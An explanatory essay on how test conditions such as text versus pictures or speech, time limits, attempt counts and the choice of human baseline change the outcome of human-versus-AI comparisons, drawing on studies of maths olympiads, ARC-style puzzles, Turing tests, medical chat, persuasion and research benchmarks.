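# How the choice of test format biases comparisons between humans and AI

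## What is a test format, and how can it change who wins?

Claims that an AI system matches or outperforms people usually come from a test that both have taken, such as recognising images, playing games or answering exam questions. A test's format is the conditions under which the task is set and scored, including the medium (paper, screen or speech), the time allowed, the number of attempts, the form of the answer, the tools and instructions available, and the method of grading. Two tests with the same problems can differ in all of these, and the scores can differ as a result.

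The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated this in July 2025 with a thought experiment about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. OpenAI had just announced a gold-medal score for one of its models, and Google DeepMind announced the same score within days. A year later an AI system got full marks, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Tao's thought experiment began with the standard format, in which each country sends six students and a team leader, often a professional mathematician. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper, and may not talk to one another or to the leader.

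Tao then altered the conditions. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reproduced the whole thread, which contains seven changes:

- The students get several days for each question. In a science-fiction variant the clock still shows four and a half hours, but the leader puts the students in a machine that speeds up time, and months or years pass for them.
- The leader rewrites the questions beforehand in a form that the students find easier.
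- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof-checking software, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their partial results and dead ends.
- The leader hints at promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
- All six hand in solutions to the leader, who submits only the best one for each question.
- If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and no record shows that it took part.

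The students still write every solution themselves, but Tao argued that a team that might not always reach bronze under the usual rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. The last change raises the success rate that outsiders see by removing failures from the record, without helping anyone solve a problem. Tao advised being wary of simple comparisons, whether among models or between models and contestants, when the competing teams choose their own test conditions.

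Tao offered no measurements, and Mowshowitz accepted the objections but doubted that they change much. He argued that nearly any high-school student would still score zero with extra days, teammates and a leader who picks the best answer, though he made exceptions for proof-checking software, internet searches and hints strong enough to earn the first point. The two positions are compatible, because an easier format can lift one student from bronze to gold and do nothing for another who cannot start the problem. The same holds for comparisons with AI. Most changes of format will not reverse a result of 90 to 5, but a result of 70 to 60 is much less secure.

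### How a format changes the lead

The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the AI, used as the reference for the AI's score. The group must be stated because the baseline depends on who is tested. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gives two baselines for the same set of tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest: the mean score of all contestants, and the mean score of the gold medallists, who are roughly the top twelfth. Many AI studies instead test people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

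The lead is the AI's score minus the human baseline in one format, and it is negative when people do better. The format effect is the change in the lead when the format changes and the underlying task does not. Let A₁ and H₁ stand for the AI's score and the human score in one format, and A₂ and H₂ for the scores in another. Then

format effect = (A₂ − H₂) − (A₁ − H₁) = (A₂ − A₁) − (H₂ − H₁).

The right-hand version is the useful one. It takes the change in the AI's score under the new format and subtracts the change in people's scores. Some invented scores out of 100 show the consequence.

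| Format | AI | People | Lead | Format effect relative to format A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | +10 | – |
| B | 60 | 50 | +10 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 65 | −15 | −25 |

Format B lowers both scores by 10 points. This changes the result for the AI alone if the pass mark is 65, because it passes in format A and fails in format B, but it still leads people by 10 points. In format C the AI loses 20 points and people gain 5, which shifts the gap by 25 points and puts people ahead. Someone who ran only format A and someone who ran only format C would therefore report different winners, and each would be right about their own test.

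The lead also depends on the scale. If a test is so easy that both sides score close to 100, the lead will be small in any format, even if one side would do much better on harder problems.

Some test conditions affect only one side. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that software does not tire, so researchers can run an algorithm through as many trials as they like. A longer session may therefore lower the human score without changing the machine's. In other studies, the two sides take the test in different formats. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* puts both sets of scores on the official scale of 0 to 100, but the human contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, while the AI gave one response per run. To measure the effect of format, researchers would need scores for both sides in at least two formats.

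### Competence and performance

Test formats affect the scores of people and machines by different amounts because different things stop them from showing what they can do. Cognitive science borrows a distinction for this from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". His theory concerned an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and linguists have to infer competence from it.

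Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that research on AI had neglected the distinction between what a system knows and how it performs. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. One cannot tell from a failure alone whether the knowledge is missing or was just not used correctly.

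Psychologists who study infants and animals regularly have to work out whether a subject fails a test because it lacks an ability or because the format hides it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which revealed knowledge that their ordinary behaviour hid. Changing the format can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

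Firestone wanted the same care in comparisons with machines, and called such comparisons "species-fair". One way to make a comparison fairer is to give the machine limits like those people have. Adversarial images, for example, are pictures with alterations too slight for a person to see that cause an image classifier to mistake a cat for a dog. The classifier receives the digital file directly, while a person looks at a display through an eye of limited sharpness. Many researchers nevertheless took the classifier's mistakes as proof that machines process images in an alien way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for alterations that still fooled them. The successful alterations added features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures briefly also answered "dog". At least part of the apparent difference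 in processing was therefore due to a difference in eyesight.

A tester can also put the same constraints on people as on a machine. Some classifiers confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, and one labeled a set of striped bars a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the bars, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels too, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", and people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. The result is modest and explains only some of the strange labels, but it shows that part of the disagreement between people and machines comes from restricting how the machine can answer.

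Sometimes the tester should adapt the task to each side instead of keeping conditions identical. Psychologists who study reward give water to rats and money to adults, because rats have no use for money. Vision research offers a similar case. Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machine accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, but the patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches based on the machine's own responses, its accuracy fell just as sharply.

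With enough ingenuity, a tester making these accommodations could excuse any failure. Firestone answered this concern with a difference that remained despite them. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing reliable from a million. Poor human eyesight could not explain the gap, because people did better. Both sides also had the same two labels, and nobody had tailored the simple shapes to people. The result came from networks of the late 2010s and does not carry over to today's much more capable models, but researchers can still rule out superficial obstacles as far as possible and put more weight on whatever gap remains.

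### Excuses for people, but not for models

Researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance less evenly to language models than to people. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) observe that psychologists apply it to people in both directions. They recognize that a student may pass by cheating without being competent, or fail from anxiety despite being competent. With language models, researchers are quick to doubt that a success reflects real ability but seldom ask whether a failure reflects a real lack of it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to resist inflated claims about AI, but they see no benefit in countering one bias with another. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, avoiding the word "knowledge" so that the definition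 can apply to a machine without treating it as a person.

Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback beforehand, and the models had received none. Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the models' prompts as a rough equivalent. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced. Nobody can say exactly how many examples in a prompt equal a human training session. Still, because such a small addition erased the human lead, the original result was weak evidence that the models could not handle the grammar.

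Deciding what to do is harder when people disagree about which parts of a test are obstacles and which are the skill itself. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about analogies between strings of letters (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or surpassed the average person at such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models' scores dropped when the alphabet was rearranged, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to keep track of positions, though they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The scores cannot settle this argument, because they show a failure to reason by analogy only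 if counting is part of that skill.

The comparison becomes more uneven when machines are scored against an inflated idea of what humans can do, a habit Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Measuring a human baseline is the obvious protection, since real participants make mistakes too. Leniency towards machines is also risky, and *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of assuming that an exam designed for people is a useful measure of a fluent language model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), therefore presents the distinction as a guard against both reading human traits into a model's output too easily and overlooking a capacity because it takes an unfamiliar form.

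### No format is neutral

Firestone's guidelines suit questions about competence, such as whether a machine sees roughly as people do. Many claims about AI are more practical and concern who would do a piece of work better where it actually happens, such as in a clinic or on a software team. Those real circumstances are the claim's target conditions. Using the artificial retina to test such a claim would be a mistake. A hospital that buys an image classifier will give it the full digital file, so a test with blurred input would measure how the classifier performs on images the hospital never intends to give it.

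A format therefore biases a claim only when the lead in the test differs from the lead under the target conditions. In the invented example, if the work resembles format C, a study using format A would overstate the AI's lead by 25 points. If the work resembles format A, a study using format C would understate the lead by the same amount. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers need to know what the work is like to tell which study is misleading.

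A text-only test is therefore a sound choice for text-only work. If a company answers its customers by email, a test with written questions and replies leaves out little that matters. The same test is a poor basis for a claim about doctors who examine patients in person, because it removes what the doctor would have seen and heard in the room. Mowshowitz reasoned similarly about Tao's team of six, arguing that if an AI company can run many copies of a model in parallel in everyday use, it is fair to do the same in the test.

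The two sides can also have different conditions. An accountant at work can ask colleagues and consult old files, while an AI system in the same office would have whatever software the firm connects to it. A test of which one would do the accounts better should give each the resources it would have in that office, even if those resources are completely different.

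## Does putting a task into text favour the machine?

Putting a task into text can favour the machine in two ways, and a single test can do both. It can raise the AI's score because somebody has already done work that machines do badly, such as looking at a scene or handling an object, and put the result into words or numbers. It can also lower the human score by removing channels that people use well, such as tone of voice, facial expression or a physical examination.

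The mathematician Alan Turing described the best-known text-only test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman, both hidden, and has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing wanted the players to type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter between two rooms, "in order that tones of voice may not help the interrogator". He meant to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and thought it as pointless to penalise a machine for its looks as to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

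Text is a reasonable choice for a test of thinking, but a machine can pass without anyone learning how it would do in a spoken conversation.

### Typed and spoken conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. After five minutes the interrogator had to say which was human, so random guessing would pick the machine half the time.

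Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, the rates fell to 36% and 38% respectively. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, which shows that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

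The conversations were short and casual, with a median of eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often mentioned writing style when explaining their verdicts. The software also delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that instant replies would not reveal which player was the machine. GPT-4.5 passed as a person in brief typed chats that hid its voice and speed.

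Machines did much worse in a spoken version of the test. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 people to judge whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of trials. When both speakers were people, listeners judged the second to be human in 87% of trials in English and 70% in Chinese. Raters scored the systems close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what was said, but marked them down for mechanical rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, flat emotion and the absence of "um" and audible breath.

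These rates are not directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's, because the systems were different and the listeners heard recordings of roughly 20 to 60 seconds and could not ask questions. One part of the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the voice. Li and colleagues fed lightly edited human conversations, along with some scripts written by GPT-4o, into speech synthesisers. Listeners judged the results human less often than real recordings, but more often than most of the AI systems. So an artificial voice helps listeners identify a machine even when its lines are good, and most of the systems had further weaknesses in how they handled a conversation. Li and colleagues also excluded many human recordings in which the speakers interrupted each other, which made the test easier for the many systems that could not imitate interruptions.

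### The same puzzles as digits and as pictures

Puzzles isolate the effect of the medium better than conversations do, because a researcher can keep the problem the same and change only how the solver receives it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around simple ideas, such as inside and outside or top and bottom, and meant them to be easy for people.

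Published AI scores on puzzles of this kind nearly always come from a text version, in which each grid is a table of digits that stand for colours. Beger and colleagues gave three models both the digits and the pictures. They took their human baseline from unpublished data on people recruited online, who had seen only the pictures. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved at the first attempt, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

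| | Digits | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | – |

o3 scored 4 points higher than people when it was given the tasks as digits. When it was given the pictures that people had seen, it scored 67 points lower than they did, or 44 points lower if it could write and run Python code to analyse the image. Its lead in text also depends on which human score is used. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives a human score of 91% on the same benchmark, which would put people ahead in both formats.

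Nobody gave people the digits, so the study measures only how the format affects the AI. Most people would probably find a table of digits harder than a coloured picture, in which case the full effect is larger than the drop in the AI's score. The picture condition also differed between the two sides, because people built their answers in a visual editing tool while the models had to look at a picture and then write out a table of digits. The models often misjudged how many rows and columns the grid had, and a single wrong cell made the whole answer wrong.

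Beger and colleagues asked each model to state its rule in words, and checked whether the rule used the idea the designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, given the puzzle as digits, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but relied on an order among the colours that exists only in the text version. Converting a task to text can therefore add clues as well as remove obstacles.

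When the models worked from digits with Python available, their scores overstated how well they had grasped the ideas. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, although another 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Scores on pictures understated the models' grasp, since o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but got only 6% right.

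In the published breakdown, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the 480 puzzles when they were presented as digits and 40% when they were presented as pictures, whether or not its answer was correct. That is a drop of 17 points, while its accuracy on the grids fell by 46 points. Much of the accuracy gap therefore came from reading the grid and writing it out again, and a smaller part came from failing to find the rule.

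Even the choice of characters can change a model's score. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which are close relatives of ConceptARC, with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&". Its accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%, averaged over two runs. They attribute the drop to training on puzzles in the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be hard for a language model to process, and one experiment on one model cannot rule that out. Either way, a score obtained with digits cannot be assumed to stay the same in another text version, let alone in pictures.

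Later work has mostly extended the text side of this comparison. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote 1,600 new puzzles on the same ideas and gave them as rows of numbers to models whose weights anyone can download. The best model solved 63%. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether stronger models could use a rule in other ways, for example by writing it as a program, repairing a faulty example or working backwards from an answer. The leading proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but the five models tested passed all five extra checks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Passing five checks is harder than passing one, and there was no human score on all five, so these results do not show that people would do better. They do show that models newer than those of 2025 can still produce a correct grid without being able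 to use the rule reliably in other ways.

### How much does looking cost newer models?

How much text favours the machine depends on what the image shows, and the effect is smallest when the image contains only ordinary text. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave three recent models the same problems as text and as images of black text on a white background. Accuracy was lower on the images by an average of 2.5 points for a set of mathematics problems and 7.5 points for graduate-level science questions. The two versions would be almost the same task for people, who read both by eye.

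Misreading was not the main cause of the loss. Lau and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, copy out the text from the image and then answer from its own copy. It got 76% of the mathematics problems right this way, about the same as with the original text, against 71% when it answered straight from the image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) suggests that the same model did worse on images because it skipped the working. It wrote an average of 32 characters when the question came as an image, against 618 when the question was typed.

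Working from pictures instead of text lowers the models' accuracy more when scenes have depth. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on statements about coloured blocks on a flat surface, such as whether a cube could pass between two other objects. For half of the statements, the flat image was misleading. In one scene, the cube would fit through the gap but looks more than twice as wide because it is nearer the camera. The models judged 76% to 86% of statements correctly from the pictures, where guessing would give 50%. When given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation instead, they got 99% to 100%. All three ran at low reasoning effort, and the definitions may have helped too, but the models could plainly do the geometry when given the measurements.

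The most extreme cases are tasks that nobody can easily put into words. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 kinds of visual task, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the patches of cloth that match a template. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Agents that could write their own image-analysis code scored 25% to 51%. The researchers designed the tasks to defeat a system that describes an image once and then reasons from the description, so the results show how large the gap can get, but not its usual size.

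AI models can come close to or beat people on tasks that use pictures, so putting a task into text does not necessarily favour the machine. On a visual grouping test in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), people scored about 72%, while several Claude and Gemini models scored 78% to 84%. In *LabOPBench* (2026), which uses photographs to ask what should happen next in a laboratory, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, 2.2 points below the average of participants with PhDs. Its score fell to 22.7% when the images did not match the questions, so it was using the photographs.

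### Who did the conversion?

When a machine receives a task as text, someone or something has usually prepared it, and preparing it can be part of the skill under test. For example, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the silver-medal standard. But people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language. For AlphaProof this was Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The students had to interpret the ordinary wording themselves.

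Tao praised the work when it came out, but noted that it needed human help to formalise the problems and a great deal of computation for each one. He limited his conclusion to problems "that can be readily formalized". Some of the solutions took days, far longer than the students had. Formalising the problems by hand resembled the rewriting of questions in his later thought experiment.

Finding the proofs was still a remarkable achievement, since the translation did not supply them. But the translation removed a step in which a solver can misread the problem, and it put the problem into the only language where the machine could check its own progress. The result supported the claim that AI could prove Olympiad problems once a person had stated them formally, but it did not yet show that an AI could sit the exam. Google DeepMind's gold-medal system showed this in 2025 by working from the problems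 in ordinary language.

Developers also choose among text versions by seeing which one works best. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles, that receives its grids as comma-separated values, a format its developers picked after comparing nine. This is fine if the aim is to build the best solver, but in a comparison with people, only the machine gets a format chosen to suit it.

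### When experts have to type

Converting a task to text can also put the humans at a disadvantage. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) shows how this can happen in medicine. It compared AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, with 20 primary care doctors in 159 simulated consultations. Actors playing patients typed to either AMIE or a doctor without knowing which. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses, and specialists who reviewed the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26 measures.

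Tu and colleagues warned that live text chat is unfamiliar in clinical practice. A doctor in a surgery can hear a patient's breathing, watch them walk in or press on a sore abdomen. In the study, the doctor got that information only if the actor typed it. Doctors also had to write out explanations and reassurance that they would normally speak, while a language model easily produces long, polite paragraphs. The empathy scores are especially hard to apply to in-person care, because doctors usually express empathy through voice and manner. Nobody ran the same consultations in person, so it is unknown how much of AMIE's lead came from the text format.

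*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested one of the advantages that typing gives a machine. People in Britain chatted by text about a policy with either an AI system or a human persuader, and the study measured how far their agreement moved on a scale of 0 to 100. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

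In the first round, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to keep to roughly human speed and length. This version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Limiting the AI to human speed and length seems to have made it less persuasive mostly because it gave less information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved, more so than the number of accurate claims. However, the restriction also made the conversations less enjoyable and left people feeling less understood. Under these limits, the AI was only as persuasive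 as some of the best debaters in the world.

Speech might have the same effect as the restriction, but the experiment has yet to be done. The debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including thinking time, whereas people commonly talk at around 150. A reply of 294 words would take about two minutes to say aloud, and many listeners would interrupt before the end. Talking would therefore speed up the human and slow down the machine, which ought to shrink a lead that comes from producing more words. Hackenburg and colleagues are more cautious, because speech changes much more than the rate. They say that people might be more or less persuasive by voice, on video or face to face, and cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

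Their last study has the same limit. Eighteen professional canvassers and an AI each asked people by text to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This study did not include a slowed-down AI, so it is unknown how much speed and length contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues first called their paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later added the medium to the title.

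### Work that is already text

One could reply that a text-only test suits text-only work, and that much paid work, from programming to drafting contracts, already happens in text. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about persuasion, noting that American campaigns send billions of text messages in an election cycle and that parties in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp.

Claims limited to a specific medium therefore still hold. A campaign deciding who should answer voters' messages can rely on the result with the unrestricted AI, because it would have no reason to slow its chatbot down. But the study doesn't prove that machines have better arguments, because the AI tied with people when it had no more room to argue than they did.

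By the same reasoning, the other studies support narrower but sound conclusions. AMIE's results are relevant to clinics that offer consultations by chat, though real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than actors with a script. Jones and Bergen's result is good evidence that a machine could pass as a human stranger in a short online chat, but weak evidence that it could do so on a phone call.

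Office work is also partly visual, because people have to read charts, scanned forms and crowded screens. In 2025, the evaluator METR found that AI systems could handle only much shorter tasks in visual computer work than in programming. A test that supplies the contents of the screen as neat text leaves out this visual work.

Whether text favours the machine then depends on who would do the conversion at work. The coloured grids of ConceptARC are stored as numbers before anyone draws them, so a company with similar data could give the numbers to a model without paying for conversion. Boxes in a warehouse don't come with exact coordinates. If an employee or a sensor has to measure them first, the comparison should count the cost and errors of that step against the machine.

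## Does a time limit favour the machine?

A short time limit usually favours the machine, because a model can answer within minutes while people need part of the time to understand the task. The advantage tends to shrink as the limit gets longer, and can reverse. In the debating experiment, an AI held to roughly human speed and length lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. Few tests slow the machine down like this. Most set a time limit for people and give the machine either the same limit or none.

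### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. A speed test, such as a typing test, has questions that almost anyone could answer eventually, but too little time to finish them, so the score mostly reflects how fast someone works. A power test has questions that get hard and gives nearly everyone time to finish, so the score reflects what someone can solve. Most exams fall in between. A student who leaves the last question blank gets the same mark whether it was too hard or time ran out.

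When a person and a model have the same time limit, a test can be a speed test for one and a power test for the other. Suppose both have an hour for a problem that takes the model ten minutes and the person three hours. Only the model has time to finish and check its work. The result then compares what the model can solve with how far the person gets in an hour.

People also have more to do before they can start. They have to read the instructions, learn their way around unfamiliar software and work out what a good answer would look like. A model reads pages of instructions within seconds and starts writing. If preparation takes a person 30 minutes, it uses up a quarter of a two-hour session but less than 2% of a 32-hour one. If it takes the model two minutes, it uses up less than 2% of even the two-hour session. A longer limit therefore helps people more, even if neither side gets better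 at the work itself.

A tight time limit still makes sense in a test of work that is done under time pressure, such as dispatching ambulances. Research rarely has to be finished in an afternoon, so a two-hour test of research skill needs more justification.

### What "equal time" can mean

Giving humans and AI the same time can mean giving them the same clock time or the same amount of labour. Clock time is how long passes between start and finish, and labour is the total working hours of everyone involved, or of every copy of the AI. A tester can also match the cost, in wages or computing bills, or the computation, which in practice usually means the amount of text a model may read and write. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

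These choices lead to very different tests. For example, a person might work for eight hours at $60 an hour, while an AI system's attempts take two hours and cost $5 each.

| What is equal | What the AI gets |
|---|---|
| Clock time | 4 attempts in a row, or any number side by side |
| Labour | 4 attempts in total |
| Cost | 96 attempts |
| Computation | unclear, because a person's work has no agreed equivalent |

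Extra attempts alone can raise a score, so an AI with 96 attempts may win a comparison it would lose with four.

Cost can change which version of an AI looks better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers tests of hacking skill with and without Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. With Deep Think, the model showed no more skill even when given a lot of computation, and it did considerably worse once the testers accounted for running costs.

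A limit on computation works well for comparing models with each other. The research organisation Epoch AI uses one for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model gets up to a million tokens per problem and has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Each piece of code it runs must finish within 30 seconds, but the model's instructions set no overall time limit. We can't set an equivalent token limit for a mathematician, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to an hour of human thought.

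### Two hours or thirty-two

The evaluator METR showed in 2024 how much the time limit can matter. Its benchmark RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, each requiring several hours of engineering from a person. One task is to speed up a program that trains a language model. Solutions to such a task can keep improving with more time.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when the time limit was two hours, but that the experts scored twice as high as the AI when the limit for the same tasks was 32 hours.

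The 32 hours were a total that could be spread over several attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how this works for an AI, following METR's method. The model got 16 attempts of two hours each. Google ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs, and took the best score in each sample. For one task, Google used the average score instead, because the task hides the score from the model, which therefore had no way to pick its best attempt to submit.

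The AI's 32-hour score is thus the best of 16 short tries. It might do better or worse if it could build on its own work for all 32 hours. The budget also measures labour, not clock time. Sixteen copies running side by side would finish in two hours, while one person would need most of a working week to put in the same 32 hours. A laboratory in a hurry might reasonably have preferred the AI even at the budget where people scored twice as high.

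Newer models have far surpassed the AI systems of 2024. Google ran the five of the seven tasks that don't need internet access, and set its scale so that a solution written by a person scores 1. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think reached 1.27 in February 2026. On the training program, the newer model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Both models beat a good human solution on average, but these scores don't show how they would compare with experts given 32 hours, because the reference is one finished solution rather than the score of people working against a clock.

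Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass rates for 37 models, taken from METR's records. OpenAI's o1 passed 7% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35%, although it scored slightly higher on average than the human solution in Google's tests. The two figures come from different formats, since Google usually took the best of 16 attempts and left out two tasks, while the pass rates count each result as a success or a failure. The pass rates are good evidence of rapid progress, but without time budgets or human scores they cannot show at what time budget people would now overtake the best model, or whether they still would.

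### Eight teams against one model

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a more direct contest that Epoch AI ran in 2025. About 40 people, some exceptional undergraduates and others experts in a branch of mathematics, competed at MIT in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Prizes were up to $1,000.

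The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, solved 22%. The difference is less than one problem, and Epoch AI treated the two scores as roughly equal. The teams together solved 35% of the problems, including every problem that the model solved. This pooled score favours people because it gives them eight tries to the model's one, while the average puts them at a disadvantage because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI thought a fair human score on these problems would be about 20% to 30%.

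Epoch AI also gave a range of 30% to 50% for human performance on the benchmark as a whole. This range adjusts for the choice of problems, not for extra time. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, and adjusting for this raised the team average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The adjustment is unreliable, since applying it to o4-mini predicts a score of about 37% on the full benchmark, where the model scored 19%. Epoch AI said only that people might improve substantially with more time, and gave no figure.

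For people, the competition was largely a speed test, because they had little time for problems this hard. A team that worked on everything together had less than 12 minutes per problem. If the members divided the problems among themselves, one person could spend between 47 and 59 minutes on each. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours.

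The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Attempting all 23 one after another would have taken between two and nearly eight hours, so it might not have finished within the teams' 4.5-hour limit. Attempting them all in parallel would have taken about 20 minutes. Whether the model kept to the human time limit therefore depends on how many copies were allowed to run at once.

AI models have since scored far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the new model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model was tested on the June 2026 revision, for which Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%.

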